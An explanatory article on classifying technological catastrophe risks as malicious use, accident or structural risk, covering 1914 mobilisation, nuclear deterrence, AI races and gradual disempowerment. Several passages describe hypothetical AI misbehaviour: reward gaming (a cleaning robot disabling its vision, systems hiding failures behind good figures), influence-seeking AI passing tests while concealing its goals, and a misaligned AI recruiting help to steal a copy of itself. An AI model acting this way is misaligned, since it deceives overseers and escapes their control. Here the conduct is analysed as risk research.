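# Malicious use, accident and structural risk: three sources of technological catastrophe, and the tragedy of the commons among developers

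## What do malicious use, accident and structural risk mean?

Researchers divide the ways a technology could lead to a catastrophe into malicious use, accident and structural risk. Malicious use is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with a technology. An accident is harm that the technology's operators did not intend, and it can result from a malfunction, human error or unexpected system behaviour. Structural risk arises from the incentives and circumstances in which people act, and it would remain even if any one person behaved differently. These categories developed in research on artificial intelligence (AI), and most writing about them concerns AI, but they also apply to chemistry, spaceflight and cars.

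A catastrophic risk here means the possibility of harm that would seriously damage humanity as a whole, with extinction as the extreme case. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) defines the related term existential risk as the risk of extinction or of some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) point out in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that a permanent dystopia would count even if people survived.

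The textbook examples of the three categories are much smaller than this. On 20 March 1995, five men from the cult Aum Shinrikyo boarded separate lines of the Tokyo subway, dropped bags of the nerve agent sarin and left. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, 13 people died and 5,800 were seriously injured. This was malicious use, and the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, although the means it used were not on that scale. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 was an accident. The engineers intended a routine launch, but a fault in an O-ring seal led to an explosion that killed seven people, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI.

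Dafoe's example of structural risk is the combustion engine. It contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombing and climate change, yet it is hard to fault any one individual or group for negligence or ill will. The Tokyo attack would not have happened without the cult's intentions, and a sound seal would have saved the Challenger crew, but one driver giving up her car has almost no effect on the climate.

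### Two literatures and a gap between them

By 2018 accidents and malicious use each had a standard reference work in AI research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as unintended, harmful behaviour that can result from poor AI system design. Their example was a fictional office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to cross the room faster. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. While trying out mopping strategies, it might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

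The paper sorted such failures by where in the design process something went wrong. A designer may give the system the wrong objective, or may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough during training. Even with the right objective, poor training data can produce bad decisions. These are all shortcomings in somebody's work, so "accident" in this literature does not mean that nobody is to blame, though some writers dislike the word because it can suggest that. The definition focuses on the designer and the system, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the paper's problems with real cases to look for aspects of the harm that such a framework misses.

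*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) dealt with intentional harm and explicitly left unintended harm to AI safety research. It defined malicious use loosely, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors, including Dafoe and Amodei.

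The report explicitly excluded indirect threats such as mass unemployment, and also "system-level threats" that come from the interaction of actors who mean no harm. Its examples were a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. The report called these threats real, important and urgent, but left them for further study. It had thus described the third category, structural risk, a year before the category was named.

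*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) restricts the related term "misuse" to the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. Others use the term for any unethical use, whether or not the user means harm. Even under the narrow definition, people disagree about what counts as misuse because they disagree about what is harmful. A government that uses face recognition to track a minority may well describe its purpose as public safety. Anderljung and Hazell therefore call misuse a contentious and political concept.

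### The argument for a structural perspective

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that dividing risks into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach and that it missed a great deal. Their essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, appeared on the website Lawfare in February 2019. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science, and the essay draws more on that field than on computer science.

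Any harm has a chain of causes behind it, and the last step before the harm is its proximate cause. In Tokyo, that was the release of the gas. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that people who think in terms of misuse and accidents tend to look only at this last step, where they find either a person who misused the technology or a system that behaved in unintended ways. They then propose policies aimed at the same step, such as ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the culpable. But the chain is often much longer, and intervening earlier may work better. Dafoe later made a comparison with cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can prevent more deaths than investment in chemotherapy.

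When asking how a harm could have been prevented, someone who treats the risk as misuse imagines the malicious individual having different motives or no access to the weapon. Someone who treats it as an accident imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that one agent could have greatly reduced the danger by behaving differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that in many situations no such agent exists, because the risk would stay basically the same if any one agent changed course. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set off the slide.

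Social scientists have long described this contrast as one between agency and structure. "Agency" refers to what people and organisations choose to do, which analysts explain by their motives and abilities. "Structure" refers to the conditions under which they choose, such as rules, rewards, the behaviour they expect from others and the technology at hand. Most explanations of social events need both. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that the discussion of AI had been almost entirely about agency. They wanted analysts to ask how a technology changes the conditions of choice, and how existing conditions shape the way people use it.

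They proposed structural risk as a perspective, not a third category, and the difference matters. In the post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a colleague stress that a malicious or careless person can directly cause an event that bad incentives also helped bring about. On this reading, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural, because anybody can examine any risk for structural causes. One can still ask how important those causes are in a given case. This version of the idea seems more defensible, although many later authors have preferred the tidiness of three separate categories.

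The argument also has a weakness, because whether "one agent" could have changed the outcome depends on which agent we pick. A single driver cannot do much about the climate, but a head of government who can change the law for all drivers is also a single agent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own historical example illustrates the difficulty.

### The railways of 1914

The example is the outbreak of the First World War. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe an interpretation in which the interlocking schedules of the European railways forced governments to make quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and so contributed to a war that, many argue, resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further and wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Bruno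 Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* takes this line as its starting point.

The mechanism is easiest to see in Germany's war plan, which relied on mobilising faster than Russia. The army would leave the eastern border thinly defended, send most of its strength against France and turn east after a quick victory. Once Russia began to prepare, every day of waiting reduced Germany's chance of carrying out the plan, so even a government that preferred peace had a reason to move early. Russia had a reason to prepare in secret, and its secrecy alarmed the Germans when they found out.

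On 1 August the Kaiser, who wrongly believed that Britain would keep France neutral, asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that it could not be done. Each army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 280 trains, and the arrangements had taken a year, according to Peter Tsouras in HistoryNet.

However, Tsouras also reports that Moltke never asked General von Staab, who ran the railway department. Staab learned of the exchange only after the war, and in 1925 he published a book to show that he could have moved four armies to the east in ten days. He had his department's reputation to defend, so his claim is not conclusive. But if he was right, Moltke was constrained partly by his own beliefs about the timetable, and a different chief of staff might have given a different answer.

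Historians have other reasons to doubt the strong version. Van Evera (1984) argues that railways, like the machine gun and barbed wire, helped defenders, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers held the advantage. If so, the technology was less to blame than a widespread mistake about it. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a scholarly forum, presents conflicting views. Marc Trachtenberg largely accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a political process that would normally have led to an agreement. He adds that only the threat of war had brought governments to negotiate, so one cannot treat the military preparations as an outside force that ruined a working diplomacy. Dale Copeland, by contrast, holds that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia. If he is right, Germany chose the war, and structure explains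 less of it.

General Dobrorolsky, whom Trachtenberg cites, shows how hard it is even for a participant to separate agency from structure. Dobrorolsky headed the Russian army's mobilisation section in 1914, and he later wrote that the war was already settled after the government's decisions of 24 July. In the same article he remarked that different men in charge of the Russian military could have avoided it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that the debate continues, but their point depends only on the modest claim that the railways raised the pressure and shortened the time for thought, which is much better supported than Taylor's claim.

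### Externalities

In 1914 each government feared what the others would do. Structural risk can also arise without such fear, when people do not bear all the harm their actions cause. In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Carbon emissions are the usual example. The emitter gets the energy, while the damage to the climate affects everyone, including people not yet born.

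The same reasoning applies to risky technology. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million from a product that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The company can lose at most $1 billion, because then it is bankrupt. Its expected loss is $1 million, so the launch looks like a gain of $9 million. For society, the expected damage is $50 million, so the launch is a loss of $40 million. The managers need not be malicious or have made any error in their calculations. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues similarly that releasing an AI system that might seek power against its designers' wishes can be rational for the developer and still very bad in expectation for everyone else. Small risks of this kind also add up when many developers take them. In a tragedy of the commons, the main structural case discussed later, the users of a shared resource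 impose such losses on each other.

Amodei and colleagues noticed the connection in 2016, describing a machine's avoidance of side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities. The robot breaks the vase because its objective leaves out the vase, much as a company's accounts leave out damage to strangers.

### What each category recommends

How we describe a risk suggests how to reduce it. The natural response to malicious use is to restrict access and deter offenders. Anderljung and Hazell trace misuse from when somebody acquires the means to when others respond to the harm, and they identify ways to intervene at each stage. A provider can check its customers against lists of known scammers or potential terrorists. Governments already limit access to prohibited chemicals and their precursors through export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Courts can punish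 offenders afterwards.

Restrictions also affect legitimate users. When Anderljung and Hazell wrote their paper, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would not generate a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They therefore support limits on capabilities where other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and the limits can be well targeted.

The response to accidents is engineering and testing, which is hard even in the case of the vase. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising the robot for any change to its surroundings, but note that it would then also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. One could instead compare the robot's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is not a safe baseline when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Hendrycks and colleagues add measures for the organisation responsible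 for the machine, such as audits and several layers of defence, so that one failure does not become a disaster.

Reducing structural risk requires changing the rules or incentives that apply to everyone involved. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this through regulation and liability, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest practical obstacle is that regulators lack resources and competence. Between countries, no overarching authority can do it, so governments would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines. They would also need the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. For this reason, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to be involved alongside engineers and biosecurity experts. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that states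 have managed such agreements before, "at least for a while".

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, says that structural risks often each need a tailored approach. It includes structural risk as a category and says some of its technical work should also help with it, but its strategy focuses on misuse and on AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions.

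## How can a technology raise the risk of catastrophe without being misused or failing?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe two directions of influence behind structural risks. A technology can change the situation in which people act, as the railways may have done in 1914. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of this is nuclear deterrence. The situation can also change how people build and use a technology, for example when competition leads companies to release a product before testing it properly.

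### A reason to strike first

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A country has a secure second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage to the attacker. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) explains that countries achieve this by concealing their weapons and protecting them in hardened structures such as bunkers. Submarines hide under water, and mobile launchers move around on land. An enemy that cannot find these weapons cannot destroy them, so it gains little by attacking first.

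Better sensors and faster analysis of their data could weaken this protection, and a simple game shows why that is dangerous. Suppose peace is worth 0 to a state and being struck first is worth −100. If the state strikes first, the enemy retaliates with its surviving weapons, and that outcome is also worth −100. The state believes that the enemy will attack with probability *p* if it waits, so the expected value of waiting is −100*p*. Waiting is therefore better than striking first unless the state is certain that the enemy will attack.

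Now suppose the state's sensors improve so much that it could destroy many of the enemy's weapons before their launch. Retaliation would be weaker, so the state would lose only 60 by striking first. Its expected loss from waiting is still 100*p*, so it does better to strike if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely, although striking is still a disaster compared with peace. If the loss from striking first fell to 20, the threshold would be 20%.

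The enemy can do the same calculation. It now has more reason to fear an attack, and if its own sensors have improved, it also has more reason to launch one. When it puts its forces on alert to protect them, the first state may take this as a sign of an attack and raise its estimate of *p*. Yet each side would still prefer to wait if it were confident that the other would, because it would then lose nothing by waiting and 60 by striking. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

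The numbers are invented, and no government decides on war this precisely, but the effect does not depend on the exact values. Nobody in the game misused the sensors, and nothing broke. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that such a war might be fought without AI, even if AI had made it more likely by exposing the weapons.

### Can AI expose the hidden weapons?

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss three ways to undermine a second strike. A state could find and destroy all of its rival's weapons, disable the networks through which the rival's leaders order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

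Several recent works argue that AI could help with each of these. *AI and ISR*, a forum post on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, says that a moderately sized group of radar satellites could plausibly keep almost continuous watch over most areas where mobile missiles might deploy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that autonomous weapons might destroy command centres and nuclear weapons too quickly for the other side to respond. The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could also improve missile defences, and that an attacker with good defences could tolerate an imperfect first strike.

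The main reason for scepticism is that an attacker has to do all of this at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* warns of the danger, but it also explains how demanding the task is and calls a truly successful strike nearly impossible at present. Many nuclear states have a policy of launch on warning, which means that they may retaliate on the basis of sensor data before a weapon has landed. The attacker would have to prevent this, track every submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes. It would also have to find the mobile launchers, which China and Russia can disperse when they are on high alert.

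Economic and conventional military superiority has not overcome nuclear deterrence. According to the interview with 80,000 Hours, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger. Yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues that Russia cares about enough, because Russia can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear escalation. A large lead in AI might likewise leave deterrence intact unless it produced the ability to stop retaliation.

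Some arithmetic connects the sceptics' point to the game. Suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea, the attacker has the same independent chance of finding each one, and a single survivor can inflict the full cost of 100. If the chance is 50%, the attacker finds all ten about once in a thousand attempts, so the expected cost of striking first stays close to 100. At 90%, the attacker finds them all about 35% of the time and the expected cost falls to 65. At 99%, the expected cost is only about 10. So sensors could improve a great deal with almost no effect on stability, and then a little more improvement could have a large effect. The calculation leaves out the defender's response, which could include decoys, quieter submarines or more submarines.

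Governments can also fear a capability before it exists. Kilian points out that a suspected ability to destroy a rival's arsenal could be enough to upset deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects that some leaders who foresee a rival gaining a monopoly on power may turn to preventive action. They need only believe that their position will be worse later, not that an attack is imminent. This danger seems more immediate than a perfect first strike, since it requires only that a government take the forecasts seriously.

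Computer networks create a related problem, which scholars call the cybersecurity dilemma. A state may break into a rival's network to find out whether the rival is planning an attack. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it cannot easily tell whether the intruder is gathering warnings or preparing an attack, because the same access is useful for both. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that many people expect AI to strengthen cyber attackers more than defenders. If they are right, states would face more pressure to get into each other's networks first and to escalate quickly in a crisis. If AI helped defenders more, that pressure would fall.

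### Competition and delegation

Strategic situations can also shape military technology. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) examines whether automating nuclear systems would help or harm strategic stability, which in the narrow sense means that no country has an incentive to attempt a disarming first strike. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders less time to respond to an attack, which is one argument for automation. AI might also make early warning more accurate. An article in War on the Rocks describes another motive for automation. A threat to retaliate may lack credibility if carrying it out would be irrational, but a computer with launch authority would carry it out anyway.

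Very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use, and the arguments against it are strong. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites earlier arguments that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that keeps a crisis under control. It notes that this earlier work had to theorise about how AI systems would reason, so it observes frontier models making decisions in simulated nuclear crises. Simulations provide some of the missing data, but they cannot show how much authority a frightened government would give to a machine.

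Governments can come under pressure to delegate military decisions to machines even if none of them wants to. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, thought that his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If every government has this policy, each has to guess what the others are developing in secret. A government that wrongly guesses that a rival is building autonomous weapons can start building its own, which gives the others a reason to do the same.

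Companies face a milder version of this problem when they decide how long to test a product. Longer testing costs money, and a less careful rival may win customers in the meantime. Before a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have had the same reasons to take the risk.

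Competition can also lead companies to hand over decisions to AI systems permanently. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains, so a company that insists on strict human oversight would fall behind. A company can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow wage and safety rules for people that have few equivalents for AI. Once people expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled workers makes automation more necessary, even if the original expectation was premature.

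### Kilian's three types

Kilian divides structural risks into three types, building on an earlier distinction by Sam Clarke between AI risks with structural causes and other risks that AI partly causes. He calls the first type "antecedent structural causes", meaning existing conditions that make a dangerous use or failure of AI more likely. His example is software developers' custom of publishing their work for anyone to use. This custom has been very productive, but a developer who publishes a powerful AI model this way cannot recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Other people can also remove the model's safeguards with a little further training.

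With "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and changes society. Kilian's example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. By repeatedly showing users content that matches their interests, these algorithms may have gradually made users' preferences more extreme and contributed to political polarisation. Kilian says only that this is widely believed, and it is hard to separate the effect of the algorithms from everything else that was dividing people.

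The remaining type, "deleterious feedback loops", involves causes that reinforce each other. China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian research and the army. Kilian argues that the policy increased American distrust and helped motivate restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions then encouraged a black market and accelerated China's development of its own chips, which gave the United States more reason for concern.

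Kilian admits that sorting causes is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. In the chip example, American policy is both a response to Chinese policy and a cause of it, so which one we treat as the cause depends on where we start. The loops are probably best seen as the two directions of influence taking turns. They still deserve separate attention, because a measure that looks sensible on its own, such as restricting exports, can look much worse once we include the other side's response.

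He also describes a slower loop in intelligence agencies. Analysts have far more data than they can read, so they have good reasons to let AI systems select what matters. The analysts then investigate the patterns the systems select, and their findings feed into the next round of selection. Eventually it may be unclear whether the government or the AI system is setting priorities, even though nobody in the agency decided to give up control.

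### Losing control gradually

Some researchers think society as a whole could gradually lose control of AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents and no single defining event. Three accounts of how it might happen differ on whether the AI systems themselves have to be faulty.

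Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading people is easier than helping them find out what is true. Machine learning works by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well, so it will widen the gap between how well we achieve the two kinds of goal. A police force that relies on such systems might reduce crime at first, but later improve its figures by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Similar things would happen in companies and legislatures, while people became richer and experts disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

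One objection is that people replace bad measures when they notice them. Christiano agrees that this will work for a while, but he expects the repairs to become too difficult for unaided human reasoning as society becomes more complex. People would then have to use automated trial and error for the repairs too, which again requires a measurable goal. States that slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. His argument assumes that researchers have not worked out how to make AI systems try to do what their users intend. A system that tried to help could warn the police chief that the figures had become misleading.

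In the second part of the post, Christiano considers AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence has a reason to perform well, so testing may not distinguish it from one that has the intended goals. Such systems would be useful and look harmless until a shock such as a war or cyberattack left society unable to recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano acknowledges that developers train systems by small modifications, so they might instil roughly the right goals before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But he thinks the goals would probably still be imperfect at that point, and from then on a slightly stronger desire for influence could improve the system's performance just as much as a slightly better understanding of the goal. He does not claim to know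 how often this would happen. This part of his account is closer to an accident than to structural risk.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) puts less weight on any particular system. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter who carries out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he soon catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one member to stay behind. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explains in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than the particular companies that fill them.

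Critch illustrates the danger with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and people enjoy cheap goods while regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that humans need and machines do not, such as drinking water and oxygen. Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed. Both versions end the same way because competitive pressure still rewards automation.

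One objection is that the machines in this story are simply badly designed. If each company's AI faithfully served its shareholders, it should notice that the oxygen they need was running out and try to reach an agreement with the other companies. A defender of the story can reply that a board may tell its automated chief executive to stop asking for approval because the meetings make the company too slow. The machine follows this instruction correctly, and the board loses some control that it would have preferred to keep. Every board might wish that the others would slow down and still fail to arrange it. This makes the loss of control plausible, but extinction requires more. Keeping humans alive might take only a small share of a highly productive economy's resources, in which case companies that did so would hardly be at a disadvantage. The strength of Critch's argument therefore depends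 on how much a company gains by neglecting people, which is not specified in the story.

Kulveit and colleagues explain in more detail why the neglect might begin. They think economies and governments serve people partly because people exercise some deliberate control, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but even more because these institutions need people. Labour receives around 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI took over people's work, they would lose much of this influence, even if each AI system did exactly what its operators asked.

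The argument's best historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less responsive to them. The comparison supports the direction of the argument, but it cannot show how far the process would go, because even an oil state needs people in its army and police. In the milder outcome, people would remain prosperous while their share of economic and political influence shrank. In the worse one, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford basic necessities.

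Taxing the profits from AI and giving everyone an income may not prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state while the state no longer depended on their taxes, so an economic problem would become a political one. They see a similar weakness in checks and balances in general, because the companies that governments regulate can also lobby governments and influence culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might also lose ground to countries that did not.

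Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one leave out collective resistance. In his view, they treat technology as the main force in history and include only feedback that makes the danger worse, whereas societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. He argues that expectations about AI could provoke a major social conflict before the technology had the predicted effects, just as customers' belief that a bank will fail causes it to fail in a bank run, whatever the state of its finances. The process might then slow down, reverse or take a different course.

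The objection identifies a real gap, although Kulveit and colleagues do argue that people may notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, and that automated surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective. This reply is convincing for a late stage, when the state no longer needs its citizens, but much less so for the early stages, when workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. Jedlička's argument does not show that resistance would succeed, however, and a violent conflict could itself be a catastrophe. Much would depend on whether people recognised what they were losing while their cooperation was still necessary. That would be difficult if they were getting richer at the time, as both Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues expect.

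## Who uses the three-way division, and what other classifications are there?

The most official version of the three-way division is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. General-purpose AI means systems that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The report is the second edition of a review of the evidence on AI that governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

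Malicious use here covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from systems that make up information to scenarios in which AI escapes everyone's control. These two categories are close to what earlier writers called malicious use and accidents. Systemic risk, however, differs from structural risk despite their similar names.

### What counts as systemic

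Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. They discuss two such risks, the effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Early evidence on jobs showed no change in overall employment but some signs of lower demand for junior workers in occupations such as writing. Autonomy could suffer if people who rely on AI tools think less critically and accept the tools' answers without enough scrutiny.

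Both of these could also count as structural. An employer who uses AI instead of hiring a junior writer may be acting sensibly, the AI may work as intended, and the job market would look much the same if that one employer changed her mind. But the definition of systemic risk, unlike that of structural risk, depends on how widely people use a technology. If two laboratories rushed to finish a dangerous system that nobody else had used yet, the danger would be structural but not systemic in this sense.

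Bengio and colleagues discuss competition between developers in a later chapter, on risk management, as one of several market failures. Besides the pressure to cut testing, they mention externalities. When somebody uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without her consent, for example, the harm falls on the victim rather than the developer. Governments may also put speed before safety if they believe other countries are not adopting comparable measures.

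There is a good argument for putting competition there. A race usually harms people indirectly, by making flawed systems and weak safeguards more likely, which then expose people to malfunctions or malicious use. Treating competition as an obstacle to managing other risks is therefore close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted when they proposed structure as a perspective. The disadvantage is that policymakers who scan the headings of the chapter on risks will not find competition there, and could easily conclude that better engineering and policing would deal with most of the danger.

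Other structural problems are spread across the document. The chapter on risk management covers society's dependence on a small number of AI models, which means that one flaw could cause failures in healthcare, finance and education at the same time. The section on reliability, which belongs to malfunctions, mentions concerns that AI agents (systems that can act with limited human oversight) could collude or fail together when they interact. This could happen even if each agent works well alone, although there is little evidence on it so far.

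Loss of control is the hardest outcome to classify, because it can belong to any of the three categories depending on how it comes about. Bengio and colleagues put it under malfunctions, but they limit that section to "active" scenarios, in which AI systems undermine people's control. In "passive" scenarios, people lose control because they rely on AI for too many decisions, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The section on autonomy covers some of this. Bengio and colleagues also consider that someone might deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control.

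The list of systemic risks is short partly because the 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The experts do not necessarily consider the subjects missing from the newer list harmless.

The word "systemic" has another meaning in the European Union's AI Act. According to a footnote by Bengio and colleagues, the Act uses it for risks from general-purpose AI models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". This usage depends on the size of the harm, not on whether it results from widespread deployment. The risk of a terrorist using a model to kill many people could be systemic under the Act, but Bengio and colleagues would call it malicious use. A company that reports on its "systemic risks" to European regulators may therefore be describing tests of its model's knowledge of biological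 weapons rather than effects on the job market.

### Who is the adversary?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind researchers group risks by the countermeasures they call for, into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. One of the researchers, Dafoe, helped to introduce the structural perspective in 2019. The researchers say that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. For instance, an AI system with harmful goals might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, which would combine misalignment with misuse.

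The main change from the three-way division is that accidents are split into misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, where the system does not know that its actions will cause such harm. The distinction is useful because a system that knowingly causes harm may try to get around the safeguards, much as a human attacker would, while a system that has misjudged the situation will not.

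"Knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. The researchers count a system as knowing the reason for its harmful output if that reason lies in the system itself or in its training, so that one could in principle predict the output from the system. A program that rejects loan applications because of the applicants' ethnicity is misaligned even if it cannot explain its decisions, because an engineer could find the bias by examining the program. If a chatbot makes a joke to someone at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, the problem lies in the circumstances and the joke is a mistake.

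The cleaning robot described by Amodei and colleagues could fail through misalignment or by mistake. If it switches off its own vision because its reward depends on seeing no mess, the fault lies in its training, so it is misaligned. If it puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet without knowing what will happen, it has made a mistake. By this definition, a machine can be misaligned without wanting to do harm, contrary to the everyday idea. The definition also means that engineers can look for misalignment by studying the system alone, whereas for the other areas they have to know how and where people use it.

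The definition of misuse is narrow, covering only users who cause harm on purpose and against the developer's intent. That is a natural definition for a company thinking about its own customers. But if a government developed an AI system to persecute a minority, its officials would be using the system as the developer intended. This would clearly be malicious use in the ordinary sense, and it does not fit well into any of the four areas.

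### Why two of the four areas are out of scope

The Google DeepMind paper deals with harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity, and its strategy covers only misuse and misalignment. The researchers leave out mistakes because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm. Where people already have to defend against attackers, the same defences should also stop mistakes. In other dangerous settings, such as heavy industry, safety engineering has a good record. Mistakes also result from a lack of ability or information, and developers are already working hard to make AI more capable. For the remaining cases, the researchers suggest keeping AI out of situations where a few wrong actions could be disastrous, checking its actions before it carries them out, and testing it in stages as the stakes increase.

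They make two exceptions. An AI system doing scientific research might accidentally invent something very harmful. Their example is mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. It might have been developed in ignorance had scientists not already recognised the danger. Armed forces might also use unreliable AI because they fear falling behind. The worst mistakes in the military case would have a structural cause, so it is hard to set aside structural risks and still be confident that mistakes will remain under control.

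The researchers exclude structural risks for a different reason. They argue that the problems are complex, that people would first have to agree politically on what counts as a solution, and that a single technical fix is improbable, but they do not claim that the risks are unlikely. Many solutions would require new norms or institutions, which one developer cannot create alone. Examples of structural risks include artificial companions that distract people from real relationships, AI that could make it easier to carry out attacks and deny responsibility for them, and dictatorships that AI makes impossible to overthrow.

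That list does not include a race between AI developers, although the researchers warn elsewhere in the paper about a "race to the bottom on safety" and hope that common standards will prevent it. A technical paper can reasonably concentrate on technical problems, but Google DeepMind is one of the competitors. Although it cannot end a race by itself, it decides when to release its own models and how long to test them. Putting structural risks out of scope can obscure the fact that developers partly cause them.

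The paper also contains two slightly different definitions of structural risk. In the summary, a harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls could not have prevented it. In the detailed discussion, a harm is structural if nobody intends it and its cause extends over a long period, so there is in principle plenty of time to respond. The slow loss of human influence meets both definitions. If two countries' autonomous weapons responded to each other and started a war within minutes, that could meet the first definition, because no single system need be at fault. It would not meet the second, because there would be no time to respond unless we count from the day the countries adopted the weapons.

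### A separate category for races

Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks gives competition more prominence than these schemes do. It lists four sources of risk: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The AI race includes military and corporate competition. Organisational risks are accidents that become more likely when the people in charge of a complex technology have a poor safety culture. A rogue AI pursues its own goals against the interests of the people who are supposed to control it.

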